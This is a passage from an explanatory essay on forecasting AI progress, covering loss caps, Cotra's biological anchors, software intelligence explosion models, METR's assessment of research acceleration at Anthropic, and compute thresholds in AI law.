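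Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws that compared LSTMs with transformers, and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Techkoll, Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. For Kaplan, the purpose of a limit is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Lorica reports that Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

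A limit on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3, which supports the point about missing capabilities. Ivanov calculates that if the results for open models carried over to closed ones, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The true slowdown could be smaller, since developers would move effort from pretraining to whatever the cap did not cover. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so this shift could make models less safe even if the cap slowed progress.

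Developers could also game the measure by raising a model's loss without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives it a probability of zero and the loss is infinite, although the model could be highly capable in every other respect. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could use subtler ones. Comparing companies' models would also require the same held-out text, a correction for tokenizers, and some assurance that no developer had trained on the text. OpenAI's source code can't easily serve as the common test, since OpenAI would have to show it to its competitors.

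A limit would not stop research either. Lorica reports that Anthropic warns in its reply that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. They would then have a backlog much like the one gw describes at OpenAI, and loss could fall sharply once they were allowed to pass the limit.

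## Forecasts that depended on efficiency: biological anchors and the software explosion

An error in the assumed rate of software progress can move a forecast by a decade. The best-known example is the 2020 biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The forecast centered on the 2050s, which most forecasters now think is too late. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the method has held up, but that one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was far too low.

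### How the biological anchors forecast worked

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution.

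Cotra then estimated how fast the effective compute of the largest training runs would grow. It grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper, or better methods reduce the compute needed. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and Alexander puts the remaining gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. With a gap that large, the growth rate matters more than which biological guess is used. Keeping only the guess based on a human brain that plans over hours to days would barely change the result.

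Cotra assumed that better methods would make compute 1.3 times as effective each year. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data, which gave a factor of 3.0. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 32 months at the first rate and every 7.6 months at the second. With these times rounded to 30 and 8 months, the compute needed halves 4 times in ten years at Cotra's rate and 15 times at Epoch AI's. It therefore falls by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 or 2¹⁵ ≈ 33,000 respectively, a difference of about 2,000-fold.

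To see what this does to the date, we can separate software from physical compute. Cotra's effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which implies 2.8-fold growth in physical compute (2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.6). Epoch AI's data gave 3.6-fold growth in physical compute alone and 10.7-fold growth in total. At constant rates, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take this long:

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
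|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only software progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting software progress alone removes nine of the ten years. Cotra's actual model was more complicated and gave later dates, so only the differences between the rows are informative. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, made a version of the model that added the effect of AI speeding up research. When Crox reran it with all of Epoch AI's inputs, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

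### Why the assumed rate was too low

Cotra had warned that this input had the least research behind it. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward AGI, because researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to reach an existing benchmark, but nobody had yet trained an AGI, so they could not do this for AGI. Alexander cites later research that suggests the opposite, because progress was slower on easy tasks, where researchers had already found the simple efficiency gains, than on hard ones.

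Using the 16-month figure unchanged would still not have been enough, though. It amounts to about 1.7-fold a year, which gives a wait of 18 years when combined with Cotra's figures for physical compute.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a better figure for algorithmic progress would have changed the published date. The reader suspected that social pressure favored a respectable-sounding answer, and that Cotra would unconsciously have adjusted other inputs to keep it. A reply pointed out that Cotra had very few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The suspicion is hard to test, but the other inputs did leave room for judgment. When Cotra moved the date to 2040 in 2022, none of the roughly five changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

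The corrected rate is uncertain too. Anson Ho's range for software progress was 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for physical compute, that gives a wait of 14 years at the slowest rate and 5 years at the fastest. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized Cotra for using single values for such inputs instead of distributions, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

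Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a change in AI so large that no compute-equivalent gain could represent it. This is the matching question applied to future inventions. Cotra allowed for breakthroughs that make an impossible amount of compute feasible, but mostly assumed that enough compute could replace methods nobody had invented yet. Alexander thinks no such shift had happened by 2026. The nearest candidate is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, but he considers them too small a change to explain the error in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

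### What happens when AI does the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who then find further improvements. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If the feedback from better software outweighs this growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating without any new chips, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

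A single number, *r*, summarizes the balance:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both rates are in doublings per year. If efficiency triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings, while research input doubles, then *r* is 1.58. Each doubling of research input therefore brings 1.58 doublings of efficiency.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the research input. If *r* is 1, that extra research is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three take:

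| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With *r* at 2, even infinitely many doublings would take less than 21 months in total. In reality something would interrupt this, such as the months it takes to train a new model or a shortage of chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson expect both to slow progress but think AI researchers could plausibly work around them.

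They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts *r* above 1. Epoch AI notes that such estimates assumed that software improved 3-fold a year. If it improved 10-fold a year, *r* would roughly double, because software would double 3.3 times a year instead of 1.58.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a single *r* assumes many weak researchers can replace one strong one. If so, enough first-year students could do the work of the researcher who led OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must also grow fast enough. Each condition has its own ratio, which must exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

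A software explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together. So this forecast depends on the same poorly measured number as Cotra's. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, and a shortage would make an explosion less likely.

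### Scale-dependent gains when compute is fixed

Some of the measured growth in efficiency may come from larger training runs rather than research, since methods such as the transformer save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it, but by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown 1,000-fold. Calculating *r* at the later date would credit research with the full factor of 4. During a software explosion compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1, and the calculated *r* would be too high.

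Scale-dependence could also hinder the research itself. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the problem that automated researchers who can run only small experiments may be unable to detect the benefit of a method that helps only in large runs. Anson Ho thought the shortage of compute made a software explosion less likely but not impossible, and gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

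Davidson's reply, published on November 26, 2026, accepts that scale-dependence lowers *r* but argues that the effect is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Davidson thinks companies usually compare the two years' methods at the 2026 scale, and proposes that they also train the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale.

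| | Usual comparison | Davidson's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The correction is small because both models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. The only remaining bias is the extra benefit that one year's new methods get from one year's growth in compute.

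A modest correction can still change the forecast. Measured in doublings, the gain falls from 1.74 to 1.32, which lowers *r* by about a quarter. The same reduction would take Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to 0.81, below the threshold. Davidson's reply is also less reassuring about published estimates that span a decade of models, because they can include the growing advantage of old inventions. He is also guessing how companies measure their progress, so he asks them to publish the figures.

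### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has seen some of this internal data. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed figures on training compute, staffing and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

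The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

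Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If compute's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution must have more than doubled. For example, if each had supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to contribute three times as much to double the total.

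This does not show that *r* is above 1. AI assistance adds to research input, and more input speeds up progress for a while even if *r* is 0.5. To estimate *r*, METR would have to publish how fast efficiency and research input each grew.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could publish its conclusion that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration.

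The difference between public and private accounts can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

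Critics have also questioned the trend lines. Mowshowitz says that the released models alone can be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward, which fit the data quite well. dprkay thinks the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. The index may also favor straight lines, since people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. The case for some acceleration is therefore stronger than the case for a doubling of the pace.

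### What each variable would have shown

Forecasters can track several variables instead of one. Each would have given an early signal in some episodes and a late signal or none in others.

| Variable | Early signal | Late or missing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | Its growth led Cotra to expect large gains from scaling in 2020 | DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute |
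| Effective compute | Software progress of several times a year would have made DeepSeek's result much less surprising | Cotra's low estimate of software progress made AGI seem decades further away |
| Prediction loss | OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, with no matching change in capability indexes | GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different abilities |
| Capability indexes | They rose faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat | They did not register the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 |
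| Price at fixed performance | The price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, a sign that the ability would soon be widely affordable | No such price existed until a model first reached that score |
| Sample efficiency | EfficientZero beat the human median on Atari after two hours of play in 2021 | Language models improved greatly while still training on far more text than a person reads |

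METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon's annual growth rose from about 3-fold before 2024 to about 10-fold. Like the indexes, it showed the effect of reasoning models only after developers had built them.

Effective compute has a different weakness, which is that nobody observes it directly. A forecaster who estimates it from capability scores can't use it as an independent warning of a change in those scores. Public indexes also lag behind what companies can do because they leave out unreleased models, which showed the acceleration most clearly at Anthropic.

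### Laws based on a fixed amount of compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model.

Software progress makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability. If the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, a developer can produce the same ability with about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP four years later, far below the threshold. The rule still covers the largest new models, but not models trained with less compute that match the ones lawmakers were originally worried about. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that can help novices make biological weapons. If software progress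 is fast enough, novices could soon afford to train such a model themselves.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would need to know by how much. At Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, they would have to divide the threshold by anywhere from 8 to 125,000 to account for three years of progress. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by 125,000 gives 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than twice what Karpathy used for nanochat's $73 training run and low enough to cover hobbyists.

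Counting FLOP more carefully would solve only part of the problem. A rule could count the compute that went into a teacher model toward its distilled student's total, so that a developer couldn't stay under the limit by copying a larger model. But a reasoning model gets part of its ability from the compute it uses when it answers, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.
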